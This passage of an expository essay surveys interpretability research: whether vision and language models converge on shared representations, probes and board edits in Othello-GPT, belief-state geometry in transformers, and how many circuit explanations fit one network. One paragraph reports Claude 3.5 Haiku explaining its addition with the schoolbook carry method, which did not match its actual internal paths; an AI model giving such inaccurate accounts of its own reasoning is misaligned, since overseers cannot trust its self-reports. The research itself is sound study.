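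CKA ranks the pairs the other way round. With one neuron, it is just the squared correlation between two columns, which is 0.88 for A and B and 0.16 for A and C. Mutual nearest neighbours depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't matter how far away C puts the horse. CKA depends on the size of the distances, and the horse dominates it. (Researchers usually scale the activity patterns to equal length first, a step this example leaves out.)

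### The original evidence and three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a benchmark of varied visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the scores fall short of a perfect 1 because of noise or a real difference.

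They propose three causes of convergence. Each additional task a model learns rules out some of the representations it could use. If one representation is best, larger models are more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. Theiss and colleagues showed that spare neurons widen the range of similarity matrices that a function allows, so the preference for simplicity must account for much of the convergence. Another possible cause is robustness to noise in the weights, which fixed the similarity matrix in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

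Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. In this world, a sequence of discrete events takes place, and each kind of observation, such as pictures or words, gives every event its own distinct description. A learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Its best solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

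where f(a) is the representation of observation a, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. Since every event has exactly one picture and one description in words, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. Apart from the constants, the dot products are therefore the same too.

Both vectors in this equation's dot product come from the same function f, so the equation determines every distance between representations. Only rotations, reflections and shifts of the representations remain undetermined. The similar equation for a language model's final embeddings did not determine the distances between them.

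Real captions don't meet the condition, because many different pictures fit one caption. Some sentences have no picture, and Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In line with this, the scores rose when the captions were longer and more detailed.

### Correcting for chance

Even unrelated models get similarity scores above zero. For mutual nearest neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of model width. For CKA, it grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of neurons, so wider models score higher even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 30-layer models have 900 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and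 deeper models have more.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the threshold τ that a score exceeds at most 5% of the time by chance. An observed score s then becomes

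(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

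Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibration can remove the trend. For example, if a small language model has an observed score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.50, their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.10, so a rise becomes a fall. In the first LLaMA family, calibration turned the upward trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers, at mid depth or at the end, instead of searching for the best pair, the trend of calibrated CKA kept its sign.

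The reply weakens the evidence against convergence. A threshold taken from the layers with the highest chance score may be too strict for the layers where the real similarity lies, since these can be different layers. But the reply doesn't establish that models converge on distances, and Shi and colleagues say only that the question remains open.

### Neighbours at what scale?

The agreement measured by mutual nearest neighbours remained after the calibration, but its meaning depends on how many pictures are compared. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find cars in the same pose and a language model can find captions about the same model of car, so their lists of neighbours are both sensible but no longer match.

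Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pictures to 0.008 for 15 million. The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the number of pictures. They conclude that the models share coarse categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

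Shi and colleagues answer that ten neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger set, so at least part of the fall is an effect of scale. This largely restates Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the agreement is coarse, meaning that it holds over long distances but not short ones. A larger set also does not lower every score, since pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept stable scores when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in the same way.

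Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. The researchers counted the neighbours that each of 21 language models shared with a vision model, and correlated this number with the language model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a program cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, was not significantly related to the number of shared neighbours, although Huh and colleagues had found a relation with older models.

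In Herbst and colleagues' tests, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 with good captions. This was higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text networks learned together to match pictures with captions. Evidently a model can learn to match each picture to its own caption without giving the two the same neighbours. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. All these scores come from 1,024 pictures and k = 10, so they don't address Koepke and colleagues' point about fine structure.

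### Why neighbours but not distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, which gives a global measure that ignores the size of distances. A minimum spanning tree joins all n points with the n − 1 links that have the least total length, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common.

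In the example with five inputs, A's tree links the cat to the dog, the dog to the horse, the horse to the car and the car to the lorry. B has the same tree, so A and B score 1. C links the car to the cat instead of the horse, so A and C share three of their four links and score 3/4. After calibration, tree overlap between vision and language models still tended to increase with capability, as mutual nearest neighbours did. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

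Some of that weakening was inevitable, because two of their three settings are very strict. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, it counts as 0.91 of a full match at the most tolerant setting and less than 0.0001 at the middle one. Shi and colleagues have a different criticism. Every minimum spanning tree links each point to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 and adds little evidence of global agreement.

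Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why an object might have the same neighbours in different models but at different distances. Suppose each model represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as "animal" or "has wheels". Suppose also that the models assign the same attributes to each object but weight them differently. Objects that share many attributes are then close together in every model, but the exact distances vary.

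To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activity pattern as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The rewritten patterns often agreed better between vision and language models than the originals did. Herbst and colleagues similarly found that about 100 dimensions, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120, contain most of the agreement. Both results suggest that models share a limited part of their representations and differ in the rest.

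### The world, the data or the architecture?

If models do converge, it may be because they have learned the structure of the world, but similar training data or architectures could also explain it. The simplest way to test the effect of architecture is to compare networks before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. For the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they also measured versions with random weights. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models were also more similar by mutual nearest neighbours, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

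Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The figures show that a high raw score is no evidence of convergence through learning, but they don't establish this stronger claim. The representations of two untrained networks given the same text may agree because both preserve superficial similarities between the problems, such as shared words. Training could replace that agreement with a smaller amount of agreement based on content.

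This superficial agreement isn't due to chance, so calibration by shuffling would not remove it. With k = 5 and 800 problems, chance would give a neighbour score of only about 0.006. Comparing vision models with language models is safer, because a picture and its caption share no words or pixels.

Agreement between trained models was also uneven. The average CKA was 0.875 up to the layer where a probe could first predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. CKA was higher for problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than for problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. The higher agreement on problems that most models got wrong fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by representing the world accurately.

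Researchers can also vary the architecture and keep the task the same. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, did this with transition models for five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned video frames into features, and a predictor, which learned to predict the next frame's features from past features and actions. The predictors all had the same design, but the study used seven different vision networks, six of them transformers and one a ResNet, an older convolutional design.

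Li and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours to compare each predictor's internal activity with that of one reference predictor, whose vision network was a transformer. Predictors that used other transformers as vision networks generally became more like the reference during training, while those that used ResNet stayed unlike it. After the first pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks' features. By the tenth pass they were often more alike again, but they had not generally become more like their own vision networks, so the increase was not simply inherited from those networks.

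ResNet's predictors also performed worse in most environments. In one pushing task they succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference. Since the hypothesis is about capable models, poor performance might explain why they didn't converge. But in the maze, ResNet's predictors succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than those of three of the transformers (72% to 74%), and were still the least similar to the reference. Something about the vision network other than competence seems to be the cause, at least in the maze. The predictors in each environment also learned from the same recordings, so their agreement could have come from either the environment itself or the particular data.

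Agreement between models also depends on the amount of data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree better on common words than on rare ones. Disagreement fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of a statistical estimate usually falls with sample size. More data apparently brings models closer to a shared representation, but that representation could reflect the statistics of text rather than the world.

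The best evidence against a purely data-based explanation comes from models that learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and others from language models. The arrangements were roughly the same, and close to how people perceive colours. But people decide what to photograph and what to write about, so images and text may both reflect human interests as well as the same world. To separate these influences, researchers could collect images and text independently but distort both in the same way, such as by making rare objects common, and see whether the models converge on the distorted version.

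Even in Huh and colleagues' idealised world, the shared representation captures only which events tend to occur together, and they allow that an event may be just a label for a set of observations. Two models could also agree on the distance between every pair of representations without either having separate neurons for a lamp's height and brightness, and this agreement would not settle what the shared states mean.

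### Converging up to what?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the Platonic hypothesis is neither true nor false until one states what is being compared and which changes to a representation count as harmless. If every invertible linear transformation counts as harmless, almost any two models with wide enough layers have converged. If only rotations, reflections and shifts do, convergence requires models to agree on absolute distances, which models with different widths and objectives generally can't do. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours lie between these extremes because they ignore uniform scaling as well as rotations, reflections and shifts.

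Besides stating which changes are harmless, a comparison of representations has to specify the measure and the inputs. The two measures ignore the same rotations and scalings, yet they rank B and C differently by similarity to network A. Two models may also have similar representations on one set of inputs and different ones on another. For example, the highest score that Herbst and colleagues report for a vision model and a language model on the Wikipedia captions is 0.143, less than half of what such pairs reach with better captions.

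Some of the apparent conflicts disappear once these choices are stated. On about a thousand well-captioned pictures, language models that know more tend to share more of their ten nearest neighbours with a vision model. On 15 million pictures, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA share fewer than 1% of their nearest neighbours. These results are compatible because the first is a trend across language models and the second is the amount of overlap between one pair. Anyone who claims that models converge therefore needs to specify which kind of agreement they mean.

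## What do probes and interventions show about the world model inside?

A similarity score can show that two models treat the same inputs as alike, but not what either model represents. To find that out, researchers choose a variable, such as the board position in a game, and look for it with probes and interventions. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to continue lists of Othello moves.

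### Reading a board from a list of moves

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so the player who placed a disc on a square may not own it now.

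In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, each coded as one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The input did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or the arrangement of the squares in a grid. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A copy trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

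The network had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%. But this low error rate doesn't show whether the network keeps track of the board or relies on rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

They therefore trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers. The non-linear probe is a small network with one hidden layer.

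| Network probed | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network had little effect on the linear probe's results but a large effect on the non-linear probe's, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

### Mine or yours

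Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing how the discs were labelled. They trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On the network trained on random games, this probe was 99.6% accurate, while their linear probe for black and white was only 75.0% accurate.

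A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = tm.

A linear probe can add multiples of t and m but can't multiply t by m. As with two-bit parity, neither t nor m correlates with c if both values of each are equally common. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time, which is what the linear probe achieved.

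In hindsight, the non-linear probe was probably doing part of the computation, by converting the network's encoding into the one the researchers had chosen. The network's encoding suits its task because it lets the same rule for legal moves work for both players. No one could have discovered this encoding from the moves alone, because a network that stored pieces as black or white could make the same predictions.

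### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe may succeed because the variable is easy to read from the input. For example, a square in Othello is occupied if it is one of the central four or if its token appears in the list of moves. A probe can therefore tell which squares are occupied using any network that preserves the list, even if the network has learned nothing about the game.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted each square from a summary of the move list that records whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago, but ignores all flips. This baseline classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for the same labels scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. Its lead over the baseline was 92% of the largest lead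 possible.

The same check weakens some claims about larger models. Linear probes on the largest Llama-2 language model explain 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and the spelling of the places' names explains 61%. For places within New York City, the probes explain 36% and the spelling 33%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A probe can roughly locate a place with "Brooklyn" in its name, even if the model has no map of the city.

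The probe may also compute the variable itself rather than reading it from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the original non-linear probes. One safeguard is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers give each word or move a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, accuracy on them shows how much the probe can learn by itself. A probe is more informative if it does much better on the real variable than on the random labels.

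Another safeguard is to probe an untrained network. The non-linear probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on untrained copies of Othello-GPT, so it could not compute the board from a random scrambling of the moves. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the probe might still compute the last step from what a trained network has already computed, as seems to have happened with the colours. The baseline also needs checking, because Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of at most about 37% for a linear probe on their untrained network, although always answering "empty" would be right about half the time.

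Finally, a probe can't tell whether later steps use the information that it finds.

### Conditions for a non-trivial world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model with conditions that address these worries. Let f₁(x) be the network's internal activity for an input x, and let g be the simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads the state of the world from that activity.

The world model is "learned" only if no function h of the same simple kind as g can read the state directly from the input, with h(x) = g(f₁(x)). This requirement is stricter than it sounds, because Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n variables, up to a smooth distortion. A network that receives those measurements may therefore contain the state without having computed anything interesting.

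The world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can compute the state from the output. If the task is to judge whether a review is positive, for example, we would expect to find that judgement in the layer before the answer.

To count as causal, the state must also determine at least some aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron's activity at 0 and positive reviews when they fixed it at 1. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so it is a causal model of only one aspect of the output.

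In Othello-GPT, whether a square is occupied fails the first condition because it is a linear function of the moves. Disc ownership seems to pass. Garg's baseline, which allows non-linear predictors but no flips, does much worse than the probe, and the output can't reveal the whole board because different boards may have the same legal moves. Testing whether the representation of disc ownership affects the model's output requires an intervention.

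### Editing the board

Li and colleagues chose one square in each of 1,000 positions. They adjusted the network's activity until the non-linear probe's output for that square changed, for example from black to white. They then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error.

The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The unedited network made more errors because it was still predicting moves for the original board. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in five successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour, presumably by working it out again from the unedited earlier moves.

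Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler edit. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction from their linear probe to the activity at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. Later layers therefore respond to these directions as the labels imply, so the model itself uses the linear code that the probe reads.

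The edits also provide evidence that a list of legal moves could not. In a second set of 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity to represent boards that no legal game can reach. The network still predicted the moves that would be legal on those boards, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edits. A memorised link between past and future moves would not explain this, because no sequence of legal moves leads to such a board.

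Probes and interventions added to the evidence from the low error rate. They showed that the network contains a readable board, how that board is encoded, and that changing it changes the predicted moves. These findings also fit a behavioural difference between the two networks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that the network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, unlike the network trained on random games. Probes also read the board less accurately in the championship network.

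### One rule or many local ones?

The edits show that the network's internal board affects its predictions, but not that the predictions always depend on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's last step to earlier layers to read the moves predicted there. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board in these later positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network appears to use both the board and some shortcuts.

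An eight-layer transformer can't compute the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because it has too few steps for 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs each move flips. Subtracting this signal for one disc reduced the errors, measured against a board altered to match, from 1.69 to 0.49. This effect was weaker than that of editing the network's board representation directly.

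Some researchers object that the network may have no general rule for flipping discs, only many separate rules for small parts of the board. Earlier work described by Cao and colleagues found a neuron that fires after a particular kind of trapping move and helps update the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to neurons to describe which board patterns activate them. According to Cao and colleagues, neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

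I think this objection counts against a general transition model more than against a state model. Flips depend only on the lines through the latest move, so even a perfect program needs local checks. A general program would reuse one check everywhere, whereas the network seems to have many partly separate versions of it. If enough of them are right, the resulting board is right, and later layers can use it in the same way. But I'd expect errors in unusual positions that the local rules don't cover.

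The network makes more errors in some conditions. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of nearly 59,000 positions, but in only 98.67% of those just after a pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, and a network that identified the next player just by counting moves would be less accurate than this. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with Garg's figure, since a network can give illegal moves some probability and still rank a legal move first.

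Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and tested whether they could be detected from the network's activity. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. Another detector, which needed no labels, scored each move by how much the activity changed from one turn to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers didn't edit the activity, so these results don't show that the network uses a representation of legality.

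More than one architecture learns a representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in relating the models' features to the board without supervision. This partly answers the worry that a probe learned the board from its labels, but it doesn't show that the models compute the board in the same way.

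### Predicting the geometry in advance

A list of moves determines an Othello board, but with other data, the state of the process that produced them remains uncertain. The best predictor then needs a probability for each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) used this fact to predict how a network would arrange its activity. The residual stream is the running total that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

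Suppose that a source is always in state A or state B. At each step it writes a letter, which matches its state 80% of the time, and then switches state with probability 0.1. Let p be the probability that it is now in state A, starting at 0.5. If the source writes "a", Bayes' rule raises p to 0.8, and the possible switch then brings it to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If the next letter is "b", p falls to 0.43. If the two letters come in the opposite order, p ends at 0.57. Every text therefore leads to a definite belief, which anyone who knows the source can calculate without looking at a network. In general, if the list η gives the probabilities of the states, the belief after the token x is

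η′ = ηTₓ / (the sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where each entry of the matrix Tₓ is the probability of writing x and moving from one given state to another.

If a source has three states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues studied one such source, for which the points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer only to predict the source's next token, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activity to the triangle, and the mapped activity reproduced the fractal.

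This result is less surprising if the output already determines the belief. In the two-state example, the next letter is "a" with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so one can calculate p from the prediction. The belief would then not be "emergent" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

A better test is a source that repeatedly writes two random bits and then their parity. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the prediction for it doesn't reveal the first bit, but predicting the third bit requires knowing the first. Shai and colleagues found the predicted geometry by combining activity from several layers, whereas the final layer alone tended to merge beliefs that gave the same next-token probabilities. The network had therefore kept information about the future beyond the next token, though not all in one layer.

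In these experiments, the training process predicts part of the network's internal representation. This prediction assumes that the source has a known and fairly small set of hidden states, that the network predicts nearly as well as possible, and that we count representations that differ only by a linear change as the same. The evidence comes from reading the network's beliefs, not from editing them.

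As with the lamp's height and brightness, the data don't determine the source's actual hidden states. If we describe each source by matrices like Tₓ but allow negative entries, the smallest descriptions that give the same probabilities differ only by a linear map. A 2025 successor, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, reports that networks can find such small descriptions even when no finite set of ordinary hidden states could give the same probabilities. In these cases, training seems to determine a compact summary for prediction, which need not match the mechanism that produced the data.

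The architecture still influences how a network reaches its beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer processes earlier tokens in parallel. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of later work, attention approximates the belief by adding up small corrections from each earlier token. So someone who knows the source can predict roughly what information the network will keep, but needs to know the architecture to predict how the network computes it. For ordinary language, nobody knows the source well enough to calculate the beliefs.

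### Large language models

Researchers who study large models usually have to discover which variables matter before they can edit them. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. They traced how the features affected each other on particular prompts, then tested these explanations by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

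For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppose the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97. Only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together determine the answer, much as the networks for modular addition combine several partial results.

To test the second path, the researchers suppressed a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and activated the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. The last digit of the model's prediction generally shifted from 5 to 8, as expected. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in different kinds of text, such as a list of journal volumes where the model had to add to find a year. This is evidence that the feature represents a step in addition and not just a phrase such as "36 + 59".

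When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explanation matched how people describe addition better than it matched the paths in the model. Anyone who relied only on the model's outputs, a correct sum and a plausible explanation, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it did the addition.

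The tracing method studies a substitute that doesn't reproduce everything the original model does, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The edits support their account of the last digit, but don't show that the model uses only those two paths to add.

In their 2026 work on a "global workspace" in language models, Gurnee and co-authors examine a model's overall organisation rather than a single calculation. In psychology, a global workspace is a shared store with limited capacity, whose contents are available to many specialised processes. Reading a variable from one layer can't establish that a model has such a store. Better evidence would be that editing a single representation, say from France to Japan, changes the model's answers about the capital, the currency and the language. Even then, separate processes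 could each be responding to the same edit, so one would still need to show that the answers draw on a shared store.

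## Does full access to the internals leave only one explanation?

When researchers edited the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, the last digit of its answer changed as they had predicted, but a different account of the model might predict the same change. A network's weights and architecture are, in one sense, a unique and complete account of it, because they determine every activation and output. But a list of several billion multiplications explains very little. Researchers usually want a short algorithm and a statement of which parts of the network carry out its steps, and many such explanations might fit the same weights.

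### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a computer to test huge numbers of candidate explanations. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR.

They tested two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted, and then interpret its neurons, here as logic gates. A neuron counts as 1 if its activity is above a chosen threshold and as 0 otherwise, and its value must match the output of a gate applied to the values of the neurons that feed into it. In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers write down an algorithm and then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values.

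An algorithm-first explanation has to pass interchange interventions, which are swaps like those He and colleagues made in their parity networks. Suppose the algorithm calculates OR (1 if at least one input is 1) and NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), and outputs 1 if both results are 1. For the input 00, OR is 0 and NAND is 1, so the output is 0. If we replace the value of OR with its value from a run on 01, the output becomes 1. So if a neuron holds OR, copying its activity from the network's run on 01 into the run on 00 should also change the network's output to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over all pairs of inputs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

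In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed every answer correctly. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to place their steps in the network.

### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer. Both neurons in the first hidden layer are most active for the input 00, less active for 01 and 10, and least active for 11. A threshold can therefore go in either of two gaps. The neuron computes NAND if the threshold separates 11 from the other inputs, and NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, if it separates 00 from the others.

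In one reading, the left neuron computes NAND (threshold −0.003) and the right neuron computes NOR (threshold 0.693). In another, the left neuron computes NOR (threshold 0.321) and the right neuron computes NAND (threshold 0.230). The remaining steps are the same in both. A neuron in the next layer is 0 only if NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, and the output neuron inverts that value.

| Input | NAND | NOR | Next layer | Output |
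|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings give XOR by the same algorithm, but they place its steps in different parts of the network, so Méloux and colleagues call them incompatible. Because of this difference, the readings predict different outputs if we copy the left neuron's activity from a run on 00 into a run on 01. If that neuron is NAND, its value is 1 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. If it is NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 0. At most one of these predictions can be correct. Both readings pass the circuit-first strategy's tests because those tests use only activity that ordinary inputs produce.

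Other differences between explanations matter less. Some of the 24 readings differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons before it were 0, which no input causes. The algorithm-first strategy also produces near-duplicates. Two of the four algorithms that fit this network are "OR and NAND" and "not (AND or NOR)", which differ only in that every intermediate value is flipped, as in the parity switch that starts at 1. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But even "OR and NAND" has two possible placements, because either of two neurons can serve as OR.

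### What changes the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers. When they widened these layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. The circuit-first figures are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

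Fewer algorithms fit when a network with three neurons per hidden layer had to learn several logic gates at once, likely because learning more gates leaves less spare capacity. The number fell up to four gates and did not change significantly from four to six. Training to a lower error reduced it only modestly, and much less than adding gates did.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each of these can complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers. The earlier layers have at least one, since taken whole they reproduce their own output, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. But the layers they searched contain only 21 of the network's 117,141 connections, so we learn that a small part at the end of a larger network can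 be ambiguous, and very little about the rest.

### A map that fits almost anything

In larger networks, often no single neuron represents a variable, so researchers look for it in combinations of neurons. They use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that translates a layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable, they translate the activity from both runs with φ, copy the relevant coordinates from one to the other, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. A program adjusts φ until the swaps have the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. Usually φ is a rotation or reflection, so researchers are assuming that the network stores each variable along fixed directions.

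The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this assumption. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without it, under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and every layer must have some activity that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

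For example, suppose a layer in an XOR network has a different pattern of activity for each of the four inputs, but no direction that tracks OR or NAND. The map φ can still assign the correct values of OR and NAND to each pattern, as a lookup table would. Swaps are a problem only when they create a combination of values that no input produces. If NAND is taken from a run on 11 and OR from a run on 00, both are 0, and the algorithm outputs 0. But φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any unused pattern that the later layers turn into 0, so the swap succeeds. Anderson used the same device, a translation and its inverse, to build his rival theory of mental images.

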